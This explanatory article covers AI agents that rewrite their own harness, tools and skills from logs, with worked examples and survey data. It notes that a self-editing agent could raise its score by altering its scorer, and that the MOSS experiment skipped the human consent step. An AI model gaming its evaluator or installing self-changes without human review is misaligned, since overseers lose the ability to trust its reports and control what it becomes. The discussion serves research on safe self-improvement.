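# Software that rewrites its own components from logs of use and failure

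## What the loop is and what it changes

Some AI systems can rewrite parts of their own software. They keep records of how people use them and where they fail, work out changes from those records, and install the changes that pass a check. Most of them are agents, meaning programs in which a language model pursues a goal by acting (running a command, calling a tool), reading the result and acting again. Researchers call these self-improving or self-evolving agents. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 108 research methods and also lists fourteen products for programmers that carry something from earlier work into later work.

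Suppose a software assistant puts appointments into people's calendars, using a small tool that converts written dates into calendar dates. One day three users paste in dates like "7.X.26", with the month in Roman numerals, and the tool returns an error each time. Overnight the system groups the three errors, finds the line of code that caused them, writes a new version of the tool, tests it on the three failed requests and two hundred older ones, and installs it. The next day the tool accepts the format, possibly without anyone at the company knowing that it changed.

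The steps of the loop are to record, diagnose, propose, test, and adopt or reject. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides the loop in nearly the same way (diagnose, propose, validate, deploy), but includes collecting records in diagnosis.

The date tool is a component, a replaceable part of the assistant. The harness is all the code and text around the language model, such as the standing instructions, tool definitions, stored memory and rules for when to stop. Shah and Kathrotia divide the harness into four editable parts, which determine what the model sees, how a run proceeds from turn to turn, how the model's output becomes a command or a file edit, and which checks happen before a run may end. The log is the stored record of runs, with their inputs, tool calls, outputs, errors and user reactions. A trace is the record of a single run.

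A candidate is a new version that the system has written but not yet installed. It has to pass a gate before it replaces the old version. In the example, the gate might require that the three failed requests now yield a date and that the two hundred older ones yield the same dates as before. A tool that read "7.X.26" as the seventh of January would pass this gate, because the gate doesn't check that the new dates are correct. Checking that requires a source of right answers, called a test oracle, which can be a test suite, a specification, a grader model or a person. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) makes a similar dependence part of its definition of self-improvement: a system gets "better" only relative to some evaluator.

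Chen and colleagues also sort systems by who validates changes. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, automatic checks produce the validation signal, while people audit outcomes and control what goes into service. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review, as in the overnight repair above. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey fall into the human-on-the-loop category, so little of the work on self-improvement covers changes made without any human review.

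### The loop in symbols

Zhou and colleagues write the agent's reusable configuration at round *t* of the process as

$$A_t = (S_t, H_t, \theta_t)$$

Here $S_t$ stands for what they call assets (memory, skills, tools and context), $H_t$ for architecture (control code, the order of working stages, the division of labour among several agents) and $\theta_t$ for the model's weights. They reserve the word "harness" for the control code; in the wider sense explained above it covers both $S_t$ and $H_t$. When the agent carries out a task $q$ in an environment $E$, three things result:

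$$(z_t, \tau_t, f_t) = \mathrm{Execute}(A_t, q, E)$$

The product of the work is $z_t$, for instance a calendar entry. The trace is $\tau_t$, and $f_t$ is the feedback on how things went. An update mechanism $U$ turns trace and feedback into a proposed configuration, which carries a tilde to mark that it is only a proposal:

$$\tilde{A}_{t+1} = U(A_t, \tau_t, f_t)$$

The last step is the accept-or-keep rule:

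$$A_{t+1} = \tilde{A}_{t+1} \text{ if the candidate passes, and } A_{t+1} = A_t \text{ if it does not.}$$

The index counts rounds of change, not tasks. A long task can contain several rounds, and an accepted change can affect hundreds of later tasks.

"Passes" is left undefined here, though much depends on its meaning. For changes to the harness, Shah and Kathrotia require that the modified code actually runs during testing and that nothing that worked on a separate set of validation tasks stops working. They also limit the amount of text the model may process per task. For products, Zhou and colleagues base the gate on the validation results, the provenance of the change (including who had authority to make it) and the scope in which it may apply. For example, a repaired date tool could go to one user, one office or everybody.

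Passing the gate is still different from being an improvement. Zhou and colleagues define the expected gain from a change as

$$\Delta J_t = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim D}\,[\,s(A_{t+1}, q; B) - s(A_t, q; B)\,]$$

where $s$ is a score, $B$ a budget common to both versions, and $D$ the range of tasks on which the change is supposed to help. The new date tool could satisfy every check on Tuesday night and still make $\Delta J_t$ negative, if it began to read part numbers such as "3.V.12" as dates.

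### Changing the answer and changing the system

If the assistant notices a wrong calendar entry and corrects it, it has changed $z_t$, its output. If it rewrites the date tool, it has changed $A_t$, the thing that produces outputs. With agents that write software the two are easy to confuse, since both changes are edits to code. Zhou and colleagues separate them with four criteria:

- **Target.** The change must affect an identifiable part of $A_t$.
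- **Source.** The system must generate the change from its own experience and feedback.
- **Reuse.** The system must keep the change and actually use it in later work.
- **Improvement.** The later work must get better, as shown by comparison with the earlier version under comparable conditions.

AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's evolutionary search for better algorithms. They exclude it under the first criterion to the extent that it optimises programs for a task without changing the agent doing the search.

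A tool that an agent writes and uses within a single task is harder to classify. Live-SWE-agent, a system for fixing bugs in code repositories, starts with little more than a command line and builds its own editing and search utilities, which it reuses and revises during the same repair. Zhou and colleagues accept such tools because their reuse criterion allows reuse within a task. They also report a comparison that bears on the fourth criterion, in which the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, rose from 70.6% to 75.4%. The classification seems fair, but a tool that disappears when the repair ends cannot help or harm the next user, so questions about review and rollback hardly arise.

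A stored note that the agent never reads again does not meet the requirement of reuse, and the survey describes storage alone as insufficient. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of EvoMap, a network through which agents share what they have learned, in which 98% of more than 1.5 million shared items were never reused. Even a note that the agent does read may not change its choices, because the note may repeat information the agent already has in front of it or give advice it would have followed anyway.

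The improvement criterion is more troublesome because, taken literally, it excludes agents that rewrite themselves for the worse. Zhou and colleagues do not apply it consistently, since they also write that a retained mechanism shows that evolution occurred and that further evaluation shows whether it helped. In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) require an agent to change itself, based on its own traces or feedback, with the aim of improving, but they do not require the change to succeed. They also require that the effect on the agent's behaviour persist and that the system have some means of exploring or starting to learn on its own initiative. Their definition is more useful for studying unreviewed changes because it leaves improvement as something to measure.

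### What the loop can change

The same failure can lead to a change at several depths. The table lists components in Zhou and colleagues' order and uses the date failure as the running example.

| Component | What the date failure might become | What the change reaches | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | A note that some users write months in Roman numerals | Requests for which the system retrieves the note | Delete the note |
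| Skill | A written procedure for unusual dates, with conditions for its use | Tasks in which the agent selects and follows it | Remove or edit the file |
| Tool | A new version of the date program | Every call to the tool | Reinstall the old version |
| Context | A line in the standing instructions | Every run that includes those instructions | Delete the line |
| Harness code or workflow | A check that blocks any calendar entry with an unconfirmed date | Every task that passes that point | Restore the old code and repair any stored state it altered |
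| Model weights | Further training on examples of such dates | Potentially every output | Return to an earlier checkpoint and lose whatever else the training added |

A skill works only if the agent finds it and follows it, but a check in the harness runs whenever execution reaches it, regardless of the model's plan. A few lines in the harness can therefore affect more decisions than a long skill file. Errors in the harness also do more damage, because a bad rule for when to stop harms every task, while a misleading memory harms only the tasks that retrieve it.

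The effects of deeper changes are also harder to identify. A trace can record that the agent opened a particular note just before making an error. A new retry rule changes which situations later runs encounter, so if an old error disappears from the log, the rule may have fixed it or may only have kept runs from reaching the point where it used to occur. A change to the weights leaves no separate item to inspect, because the effect of a training example spreads over behaviour that may be unrelated to the original error. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes changes around the model as typically faster and easier to reverse, and changes to the model as slower but more stable in consolidating gains across tasks.

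Research and products both favor shallower changes. Of the 108 methods that Zhou and colleagues classify, 51 mainly change assets, 43 architecture and 14 weights. None of the fourteen products they cover publicly documents training its deployed model on what happened in a particular user's repository. The order from assets to weights ranks changes by reach, not value, so a well-tested note may be more useful than a clever rewrite of the control code.

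### Frequent use and repeated failure

Usage patterns and failure modes in the logs are two different reasons for change. Usage patterns are things people or agents do often. If forty employees ask the assistant every Monday to turn a column of delivery dates into reminders, the system might write a tool that does it in one call, even though nothing has gone wrong. Failure modes are things that go wrong repeatedly, like the Roman numerals.

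A habit may be common because it is good or because the present tool forces people into it, so a loop that speeds up common behaviour will speed up workarounds too. A logged failure is clearer evidence of a problem, but it is often a poor guide to the cause. Shah and Kathrotia point out that a single failed run mixes random slips by the model (a mistyped search pattern, a tool that timed out once) with structural faults in the harness, and that a system which reflects on one run cannot tell them apart. They recommend grouping failures across many runs and then looking at where the run broke down. If the model identified the right repair but an editing tool rejected its format, the harness is at fault. If every tool call worked and every attempt still got the substance wrong, the limit lies in the model, and the system should not propose a harness edit.

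Some failures produce no error in the log. When the date tool reads "3/4/26" as the fourth of March for a user who meant the third of April, the log records a success, and only the user's correction reveals the mistake. Existing methods use this kind of evidence least. Zhou and colleagues found that 99 of the 108 methods draw on execution outcomes such as tests and builds, while 5 draw on human judgments such as corrections, rejections and review comments.

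### Where the idea comes from

Genetic programming already contained the propose and test steps. It mutates and recombines programs, scores each with a fitness function, keeps the best and repeats. GenProg later applied the method to bugs in existing software. In such work the search changes a program while the search procedure stays fixed. Ren and colleagues trace the idea of changing the procedure too to Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose 1987 framework let evolution act on learning procedures as well as solutions. A few years earlier, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had stored its own rules of thumb as pieces of code that it could modify and test. On Schmidhuber's account, its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the results and pruned the unproductive rules by hand. (Schmidhuber also co-wrote the survey that relays this judgment.) Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003 would rewrite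 its own code only after proving that the rewrite helps.

Engineers of large computer systems arrived at a similar loop out of practical concerns. In 2001 IBM published a manifesto warning that software with tens of millions of lines of code was becoming too complex for people to manage. Kephart and Chess (2003) described the proposed remedy, autonomic computing, in which systems manage themselves according to high-level objectives that administrators set. In one of their scenarios, which closely resembles present practice, a system monitors its own use, installs an upgrade, runs a regression test to check whether anything has broken, and returns to the older version if it finds errors.

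The standard loop has four steps, monitor, analyse, plan and execute, which share a store of knowledge. Engineers call it MAPE-K. In IBM's slides (2004), monitoring collects details from the system and organises them into situations, and analysis determines whether a change is necessary. *Embedded System Evolution in IoT System Development Based on MAPE-K Loop Mechanism* (2022) describes the cycle more fully. Logs and sensors reveal a problem, analysis looks for its cause, planning chooses actions, execution carries them out, and monitoring resumes on the results. The shared knowledge includes historical logs and policies. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) sets out the field's basic distinction between a managed system, which serves users, and a managing system, which adjusts it. In the office example, the date tool belongs to the managed system and the overnight repair process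 to the managing system.

The four named steps of the older cycle include no test before execution, so a bad change shows up when monitoring resumes. The accept-or-keep rule adds a decision before a change is adopted. The larger difference is in planning. *Self-Adaptive Large Language Model (LLM)-Based Multiagent Systems* (2023) describes the classical planning stage as narrowing the analysis down to a specific set of actions, whereas a language model can write a program that no engineer foresaw. Ren and colleagues argue that earlier self-modifying programs had to search enormous spaces of low-level code or raw weights, and that natural language drastically shrinks the search. The managing system can now also edit itself, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does when it rewrites the code of the coding agent that makes its edits.

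### What the different kinds of study can show

Evidence on such loops comes from several kinds of work, which address different questions. A theorem holds for every system that meets its assumptions, but it does not establish whether a given product meets them. Experiments in genetic programming and program repair use known bugs and provide a long record of how searches behave when a test suite is the only check on their results. However, they mostly repair a program separate from the one doing the repair, so they apply to agents that repair themselves only by analogy.

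Benchmark runs of self-rewriting agents show that scores can rise over successive rounds, but often they cannot show why. Zhou and colleagues warn that the same tasks may be used to generate the experience, select the winning version and calculate the final score, in which case the agent may only have adapted to those tasks. Controlled comparisons address this by running a frozen copy of the agent beside the changing one, with the same observations, tools and budget, on tasks that were not used to make or choose the changes. An average can still mislead, because a change that solves twelve previously failed tasks in a hundred and breaks eight previously solved ones appears as a gain of four points. Zhou and colleagues therefore want the two rates reported separately.

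Records from deployed software cover real users, real faults and long periods, but seldom include an unchanged copy of the software for comparison. In one system that turns accepted code-review comments into standing rules, Zhou and colleagues find evidence that corrections persist across sessions, but they have too few sessions and no control group to show that the rules improved the work. Chen and colleagues note that outsiders can see practice inside the leading AI companies only through what those companies publish. A documented case of harm shows that a failure can happen, and sometimes how, but not how often. Experiments that plant faults can measure how often a safeguard catches them, but only under the experiment's conditions and for faults that someone thought to plant.

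## From a logged failure to a replaced component, step by step

### What to log

Each later step of a repair uses different information from the log. To find a suspect component statistically, the system needs only a record of which components were active in each run and whether the run failed. To replay a failure, it has to give the agent the same request in the same circumstances, so it also needs the exact input, the versions of the tools and instructions then in use, any stored notes the agent retrieved, and the replies from outside services. If the calendar assistant logs a failed date conversion but discards the pasted text, nobody can test a repair against the real case.

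Diagnosis also needs a record of the intermediate steps. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes the useful record as the sequence of observations, reasoning steps and tool calls. Any agent can produce such a record, so debugging methods built on it should work for different kinds of agents.

*TrajAudit* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed runs of coding agents, notes that a run's trace may be too long for a language model to read at once, and that tool outputs fill it with irrelevant code and file listings. Cutting the trace down to a list of actions would remove the agent's recorded reasoning, where the mistake often first becomes visible. A sensible compromise is to store everything and let the diagnosing model open only the parts it needs.

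The mark that separates failed runs from successful ones is not fully reliable, because a run can execute faulty code, do the wrong thing along the way, and still produce the correct result. In *On the Accuracy of Spectrum-based Fault Localization*, Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund (2007) give the example of a program that should sort fractions but swaps only their numerators. On the list 4/1, 2/2, 0/1, the wrong swaps happen to cancel out, so the result is correct and the log would record a success.

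### Grouping failures and shrinking them

Three date conversions that end in the same error message are easy to group. Comparing the message, the component that raised it and the step just before works well for crashes. But agents often fail without crashing, and then the evidence is free text that differs from run to run. A language model can help by judging which descriptions mean the same thing. In *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025) use one this way to group the individual steps of a run, first by the agent that acted and then by the similarity of action and result. The same technique could group whole failures, though they did not test that.

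Grouping can combine failures that have different causes or separate failures that share one. "Tool timed out" may cover both a slow server and an oversized query, and a candidate written for both will probably fix at most one. A single fault may also produce five different messages and prompt five overlapping repairs. The replay gives a partial check, because a candidate that fixes only some of the failures in a group suggests that the group had more than one cause.

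The next step is to shrink the failure. A user may have pasted a forty-line email of which only two lines matter, and a smaller case is faster to replay and easier to diagnose. The standard method is delta debugging, which *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) demonstrated on the Mozilla web browser. Mozilla had crashed after 95 user actions, and delta debugging reduced these to 3. It also cut 896 lines of HTML to the single line that caused the failure. The study took 139 automated test runs, or 35 minutes on a computer of the time.

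The algorithm, ddmin, works as follows:

1. Cut the failing input into two pieces and test each one alone. If a piece still fails, keep only that piece and start again from it.
2. If no piece fails alone, remove one piece at a time and test what is left. If the remainder still fails, discard the removed piece for good and continue from there.
3. If neither works, cut the input into twice as many pieces and repeat.
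4. Stop when the pieces are single elements and no removal preserves the failure.

Suppose the date tool crashes on an eight-line email, and the crash requires both line 3, which has the date, and line 6, which has a time zone. The algorithm tests each half of the email, and neither crashes the tool. It then splits the email into four pairs of lines. No pair crashes the tool alone, but the tool still crashes after the algorithm removes lines 1 and 2, and again after it also removes lines 7 and 8. The algorithm then tries removing the remaining lines one at a time, drops lines 4 and 5, and returns lines 3 and 6.

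The result is "1-minimal", meaning that removing any one remaining element makes the failure disappear. It may not be the smallest possible case, because removing two elements together might still leave a failure. *SkillReducer* (2026) gives a stronger guarantee, that no smaller part of the result still causes the failure, but it assumes that adding material to a failing input never fixes it. Pasted text often violates that assumption, since an extra sentence can give the agent the information it needed.

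Delta debugging also assumes that a test gives the same result each time. An agent may fail on a request in only six runs out of ten, and a chance pass would make the algorithm keep material it could have discarded. Each test therefore needs several runs, and the number depends on how often the failure occurs. At five minutes each, 139 agent runs would take nearly twelve hours.

The small case may also fail for a different reason from the large one. If the test distinguishes only "pass" from "fail", the reduction algorithm will accept any crash, and the model then repairs the wrong bug or writes too narrow a fix. To avoid this, *SEDCoT* (2026), a method for translating old COBOL programs with a language model, gives the model the full input in the early rounds and shrinks it only in the last. An engine could also require the reduced case to fail with the same message in the same place, although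 that helps less with wrong answers than with crashes.

Delta debugging also works on things other than lines of input. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) runs ddmin on the worked examples inside a prompt to learn how the model uses them. Engineers also run delta debugging on changes to a program. If last night's update altered thirty lines of a skill file and something broke, it can find the lines responsible.

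### Locating the faulty part

A failed run may pass through a dozen components, and the question is which one to repair. The statistical approach compares failing runs with passing ones and looks for components that turn up mainly in the failures. A common measure is the Ochiai score, which came to software from molecular biology:

$$s(c) = \frac{n_{cf}}{\sqrt{n_f \times n_c}}$$

Here $n_{cf}$ is the number of failing runs that used component $c$, $n_f$ is the total number of failing runs, and $n_c$ is the number of runs that used $c$, whether they passed or failed. The score is 1 if the component ran in every failing run and no passing run, and 0 if it never ran in a failing run.

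In an example set of 100 runs of the office assistant, 10 failed and 90 passed. Component A, the date tool, ran in 20 of them, 9 that failed and 11 that passed. Component B, which looks up the user's contacts, ran in 90, all 10 that failed and 80 that passed.

$$s(A) = \frac{9}{\sqrt{10 \times 20}} \approx 0.64 \qquad s(B) = \frac{10}{\sqrt{10 \times 90}} \approx 0.33$$

B ran in every failure, but the score discounts this because B runs nearly every time anyway. Counting only failures would cast suspicion on B. The one failure in which A did not run may have a different cause, in which case it belonged in another group.

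The score measures association, so a component can score high without causing any failures. A routine that apologises to the user after an error would run in all 10 failures and no successes, giving it the maximum score of 1. Components that always run together get identical scores. A more serious problem for agents is that the method can barely assess anything present in every run. The standing instructions took part in all 100 runs, so they score 0.32 whether they are faultless or caused all 10 failures. To test them, the system has to change them and run the requests again.

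The evidence for the Ochiai score comes from small programs with known bugs. In *An Evaluation of Similarity Coefficients for Software Fault Localization*, Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund found that it reduced the code a programmer had to inspect by 5% on average compared with the next best measure. In the 2007 follow-up, Abreu and colleagues used 120 faulty versions of seven programs, each with a single fault. With the ranking, a programmer had to inspect about 20% of the code on average. Six failing runs were enough to reach the best accuracy on average, while adding up to about twenty passing runs sometimes improved the ranking and sometimes made it worse. Needing only six similar failures is encouraging for an engine that learns from the logs of a service with thousands of users, but six is a lot for an assistant used by one person.

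Ge and colleagues adapted the idea to agents in a method called FAMAS. It reruns a failed task 20 times and uses a language model to convert the logs into uniform steps that record who acted, what they did and what state resulted. It then scores each step by how often it appears in failing and passing runs. The formula resembles Ochiai's, with some corrections. One compares each action with the same agent's other actions, so that rarely active agents aren't overlooked. Another gives extra weight to actions that recur in the original failed run. Ge and colleagues tested FAMAS on 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three human experts had marked the agent and the action responsible for each failure.

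| Method | Finds the responsible agent | Finds the responsible action |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 24% | 14% |
| Language model reads the whole log at once | 52% | 10% |
| Language model reads step by step | 28% | 13% |
| Language model repeatedly halves the log | 32% | 14% |
| Ochiai score over the repeated runs | 54% | 22% |
| FAMAS | 58% | 29% |

In this test the language model did no better than chance at naming the action that caused the failure. Ge and colleagues show how that can happen with an example in which an agent searched the web with a badly worded query, got useless results, and later repeated much the same search. The model blamed a different step, where the log contained the words "Error" and "file not found", because the search that ruined the run had produced no error. The model was GPT-4o, from 2024, so the comparison probably understates what a current model could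 do with the same logs. Even the best method in the table named the wrong action in seven cases out of ten, and it took an average of 105 minutes per failure. It also requires a task that can safely run twenty times, which rules out tasks such as sending real invitations.

*TrajAudit* aims to find the earliest decisive error, the first step at which the agent makes the mistake that leads to failure. Later errors often result from it, so a system that repairs the last visible error may leave the cause in place.

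Newer systems have a coding agent investigate failures, rather than asking a model to diagnose them in a single reading. *AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave such an agent the traces, the harness's source code and instructions to consider alternative explanations, and let it retrieve details of the trace as needed. The resulting harness solved 62.0% of test tasks on GAIA2, a benchmark of errands in a simulated smartphone, compared with 57.8% when a single model call did the diagnosis. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because scores for the weaker version varied by nearly four points between test runs. But after 25 rounds the investigating agent had also produced 13 changes that improved results on the tasks at hand, compared with 5 for the single call.

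### Writing, testing and installing a candidate

Once the system has identified the likely cause of a failure, it has to choose what kind of change to make. A model tends to add text rather than change code. Park and colleagues found that an agent free to edit the harness as it liked produced text changes 91.5% of the time. To counter this, they gave the agent a list of nine kinds of change and a schedule that put code changes before text changes. They also barred it from editing code related to the evaluation, since a candidate could otherwise raise its score by altering the scorer.

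A system can replay the failed requests, check that nothing else broke, and also test a candidate on tasks not used to write it. AutoSaddler first runs each candidate on the small batch of tasks that produced the diagnosis. If the score improves, it runs the candidate on a separate development set. At the end, it picks the version with the best development score and runs that version on test tasks it has not used before.

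Without the separate set, and without a step in which the system reviewed what each change had fixed and broken, the final harness solved 50.6% of the GAIA2 test tasks, fewer than the 53.0% solved by the original agent. In round 20, for example, this unchecked version added a tool for sending progress messages and forced the agent to use it whenever it tried to send an ordinary message. That may have helped with the current batch, but the share of previously solved development tasks that now failed rose from 8% to 22%. The full system rejected a similar change in round 4.

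How to install a candidate depends on its type. A skill or a memory note is a file, and the agent can read the new version at its next task. Harness code is already running, so the system must stop the old version and start the new one without losing conversations or saved data. Something outside the agent has to do this, because the agent cannot start the new version once its own code has stopped.

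### MOSS, a complete case

*MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine that covers every step from the log to the installed change. The engine works on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people use through chat services such as WhatsApp and Slack. OpenClaw runs in a container, a sealed package that holds a program and everything it needs. The container is built from a stored template called an image. MOSS adds a supervising program that runs outside the container and keeps running when the container stops.

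MOSS scans each user session on a schedule. It splits any new content into chunks, has a model score them on several key points, and adds chunks with a weak or missing point to a batch. When a user complains, the assistant can also flag the conversation, which triggers the same scan for that session immediately. Each conversation has its own batch, which closes at eight chunks by default. Because MOSS groups failures by conversation rather than by cause, a batch may contain unrelated faults, and a single fault that affects eight users in separate conversations ends up in eight batches.

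A start command, which the user can give through the assistant, sets the repair going. Each round has seven stages:

1. **Locate** reads the failed traces and writes a diagnosis without suggesting a fix.
2. **Plan** names the root cause and specifies which files to change.
3. **Plan-Review** approves the plan, or rejects it as misdirected or too narrow.
4. **Implement** writes the code.
5. **Code-Review** compares the code with the plan and approves or rejects it.
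6. **Task-Evaluate** scores the new version on four to seven key points per task, from "strong" down to "missing".
7. **Verdict** decides whether the batch is fixed, needs more work, exceeds the model's ability or cannot be fixed within the present harness.

An ordinary program sets the order of the stages, and an outside coding agent such as Claude Code or OpenAI Codex carries them out. The operator can assign different stages to different providers but doesn't have to, so the same model can write a change, review it and grade the result.

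Between code review and scoring, MOSS builds a new image and replays the batch in several short-lived containers. The agent processes each failed request several times, isolated from the live assistant and the user's saved data. This protects the user but makes the replay less realistic. A fault that depends on the assistant's memories of a user may not appear in a container without them, and the candidate would then seem to have fixed it.

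The comparison with the old version also has a weakness. MOSS scores the old version on the original transcripts and doesn't run it again. Those transcripts are in the batch because the runs went badly, and some runs go badly by chance, so fresh runs would look better on average even with unchanged code. Replaying the batch on the old image as well would distinguish the effect of the repair from chance, and would require only some more computing.

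If the verdict is that the batch is fixed, MOSS notifies the user through the assistant and waits. The user can inspect the plan, the code changes and the scores before giving the order to apply. That order deserves some caution because, when several rounds pass without improvement, MOSS may change a verdict of "more work needed" to "converged" and offer the best version so far. That version may not have fixed the problem.

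After the order, the supervisor restarts the assistant from the new image. For 90 seconds, it checks every five seconds that the container is running, that the container has sent a heartbeat within the last 30 seconds, and that two status commands succeed. Three good checks in a row confirm the change. Otherwise, the supervisor returns to the last image known to work. Conversations, memory and passwords are on separate storage, so neither the update nor a rollback erases them.

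These probes catch a version that won't start or soon hangs, but they can't detect mistakes in one that keeps running, such as booking meetings on the wrong day. Restoring the old image also doesn't undo anything the new version wrote to the user's storage.

Cai and colleagues tested the whole process on four tasks from Claw-Eval, a benchmark for such assistants, using DeepSeek V3.2 as the underlying model. Two tasks involved auditing urgent support tickets against agreed response times, and two involved tracing failing restock jobs through several services. Each came in a Chinese and an English version. They ran every task three times before the change and three times after it.

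| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket audit, Chinese | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Ticket audit, English | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Restock trace, Chinese | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Restock trace, English | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.61 |

The gain is large and appears on all four tasks, but nearly half of it comes from the English restock task, the only one whose average reaches the benchmark's pass mark of 0.75. The wide gap between the two language versions of the restock trace suggests the repair is less reliable than the mean implies.

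The experiment shows that the process can carry a change from a batch of failures to a running assistant. It doesn't show whether the change helps or harms performance on other tasks, because the same four tasks supplied the failures and measured the repair, and Cai and colleagues report no held-out tasks. The process also acknowledged its own request for consent so that the evaluation could finish without a person. The experiment therefore didn't test whether users would catch a bad candidate at the consent step.

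### Can code edits reach faults that text edits cannot?

The main argument for MOSS is that earlier assistants could change only text, such as skills, prompts and memories, while some faults lie in code. If the harness delivers a message to the wrong conversation or runs two operations in the wrong order, better instructions to the model won't help, because the model doesn't control either step. Cai and colleagues add that code takes effect whether or not the model complies, and that written guidance becomes less effective as more of it accumulates.

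The argument is correct almost by definition for faults of that kind. Cai and colleagues expect the share of such faults to grow as harnesses become more complex, but they give no count.

Cai and colleagues' own case is a poor example of their claim. MOSS traced the bad audits to the model looking up many tickets in a single shell command and then misreading the merged results. The repair added 177 lines of code across three files. Part of it blocks the combined command before it runs. The rest detects a result that covers several items and inserts a text hint about how to handle it, which the model must read and follow. An instruction to look up one ticket at a time might have worked about as well. They didn't try a text-only repair, so the experiment can't settle whether one would have fixed the fault.

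Better evidence comes from AutoSaddler, which changes both code and text. Park and colleagues count a change as code if it alters what the program does, and as text if it alters only wording, even when code inserts that wording at the right moment. By their definition, the hint in the MOSS repair would be text. Code changes fixed failing tasks about as often as text changes (55% against 58%) but broke working ones about half as often (8% against 17%).

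That advantage is plausible because a new tool does nothing until the agent calls it, whereas the model receives a new rule in its instructions on every task. But Park and colleagues did not assign the two kinds of change at random. Code changes came first by design, when the harness still had its most obvious faults, and text changes addressed what remained. The agent also chose each change to suit the failure. A fair test would compare a code repair and a text repair for each failure.

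Comparing whole methods gives similar results. Park and colleagues compared AutoSaddler with GEPA, which rewrites only the prompt, and Meta-Harness, which lets a coding agent edit the harness freely. All three used the same underlying model. The figures are percentages of test tasks solved.

| Method | What it may change | GAIA2 | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | Nothing | 53.0 | 37.3 | 40.0 |
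| GEPA | Prompt text | 54.6 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| Meta-Harness | Text and code | 53.2 | 35.3 | 43.3 |
| AutoSaddler | Text and code | 62.0 | 46.9 | 50.0 |

SWE-Bench Pro consists of programming tasks in large repositories, and Terminal-Bench of jobs at the command line. Meta-Harness has access to code and GEPA doesn't, but Meta-Harness scores higher on only one benchmark, by less than a point, and on SWE-Bench Pro it ends up below the harness it started from, so access to code doesn't seem to be what matters. AutoSaddler beats both, but it also diagnoses and selects more carefully, so its lead can't be credited to code edits alone. Each figure also comes from a single optimisation run, and when Park and colleagues repeated AutoSaddler's run on GAIA2, they got 58.6% instead of 62.0%.

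Code can express everything the text methods can and more, as Cai and colleagues say, but a larger space of possible changes helps only if the system finds the good ones. The agent that could edit anything made nine tenths of its changes to text. I expect the quality of the diagnosis to matter more than the choice between text and code, except where the fault is plainly in something the model can't affect.

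### Turning frequent use into a component

The same process can also start from successes. The forty employees who turn delivery dates into reminders every Monday leave many successful runs of one procedure in the log, and the system can extract that procedure, store it and offer it the next time. Since there is no failure to reproduce, the test is whether the new component gives the same results as the old, longer way with less effort.

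Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, is the usual historical example. It extracts working programs from its play and stores them in a library. Zhou and colleagues describe the stored skills as executable and composable, meaning that the agent can rerun them and combine them into larger skills. In the office, the Monday procedure would become a program that takes the column and creates the reminders. Such a skill does the same thing each time the agent calls it, but a change in the column's format can break it.

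Agent Workflow Memory extracts recurring routines from the traces of tasks, and later tasks can follow them with their own details. For the reminders, a routine might be to find the date column, ask about ambiguous dates, create the entries and confirm the number. Because the agent still has to carry out each step, a routine can work even after a column is renamed, which would break a fixed program. However, the model can also make a new mistake at each step.

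SkillClaw (2026) maintains a collection of skills shared by all its users and revises it based on their experience. One office's solution to the reminder problem can therefore reach another office that has never faced it. In Cai and colleagues' comparison, SkillClaw changes only skills and leaves prompts, memory and harness code as they are.

Pooling users' logs helps when a single user's log contains too few failures. If a useful diagnosis needs around six failures, as it did in the small programs that Abreu and colleagues studied, one user may take months to produce them, while a thousand users might do so in a morning. But users' habits differ. If most users write the month first, a shared date skill may end up reading every date that way, and the minority will get wrong entries without any error in the log. A shared store therefore needs to record where each skill came from and which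 users it worked for.

As a skill library grows, the agent has more skills to choose from. It usually picks one by a short description, and a description that is too long or vague wastes space or leads the agent to the wrong skill. *SkillReducer* uses delta debugging to shorten these descriptions. It splits a description into clauses, removes some, and checks whether the agent still picks the right skill for a set of test requests. Every clause that remains is needed for those requests. The method can remove a clause that matters only for a rare request if the test set doesn't include such a request.

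## What theory says a loop can prove or learn from logs

A candidate change can pass every test a loop runs and still make the system worse. In principle, the loop could avoid this by installing a change only after proving that it helps. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes what such a system would need.

### Changing only after a proof

A Gödel machine starts with a program that has two parts. One part interacts with the outside world, though it may do so poorly. The other part, the proof searcher, looks for proofs about the machine itself. The designers supply axioms, statements the machine uses without proof. The axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory, how the environment may respond, what the initial program is, and what counts as success.

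A utility function defines success. Schmidhuber's standard example is the reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

$$u(s, Env) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r(\tau)\ \Big|\ s, Env\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the machine at the current time $t$, $Env$ is the state of its environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, and $T$ is the end of the machine's lifetime. $\mathbb{E}_\mu$ is an average over the ways the environment might respond. For the calendar assistant, the reward could be one point for each correct entry, minus a penalty for computing time.

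The searcher produces pairs, each made up of a program that would rewrite the machine and a proof about that program. The machine runs the rewrite only if the proof establishes that

$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep the present program})$$

This condition is hard to meet because the present program would keep searching, so its utility includes the value of any better rewrite it might find later. A small improvement doesn't qualify if installing it would get in the way of a much better one that the search would soon find.

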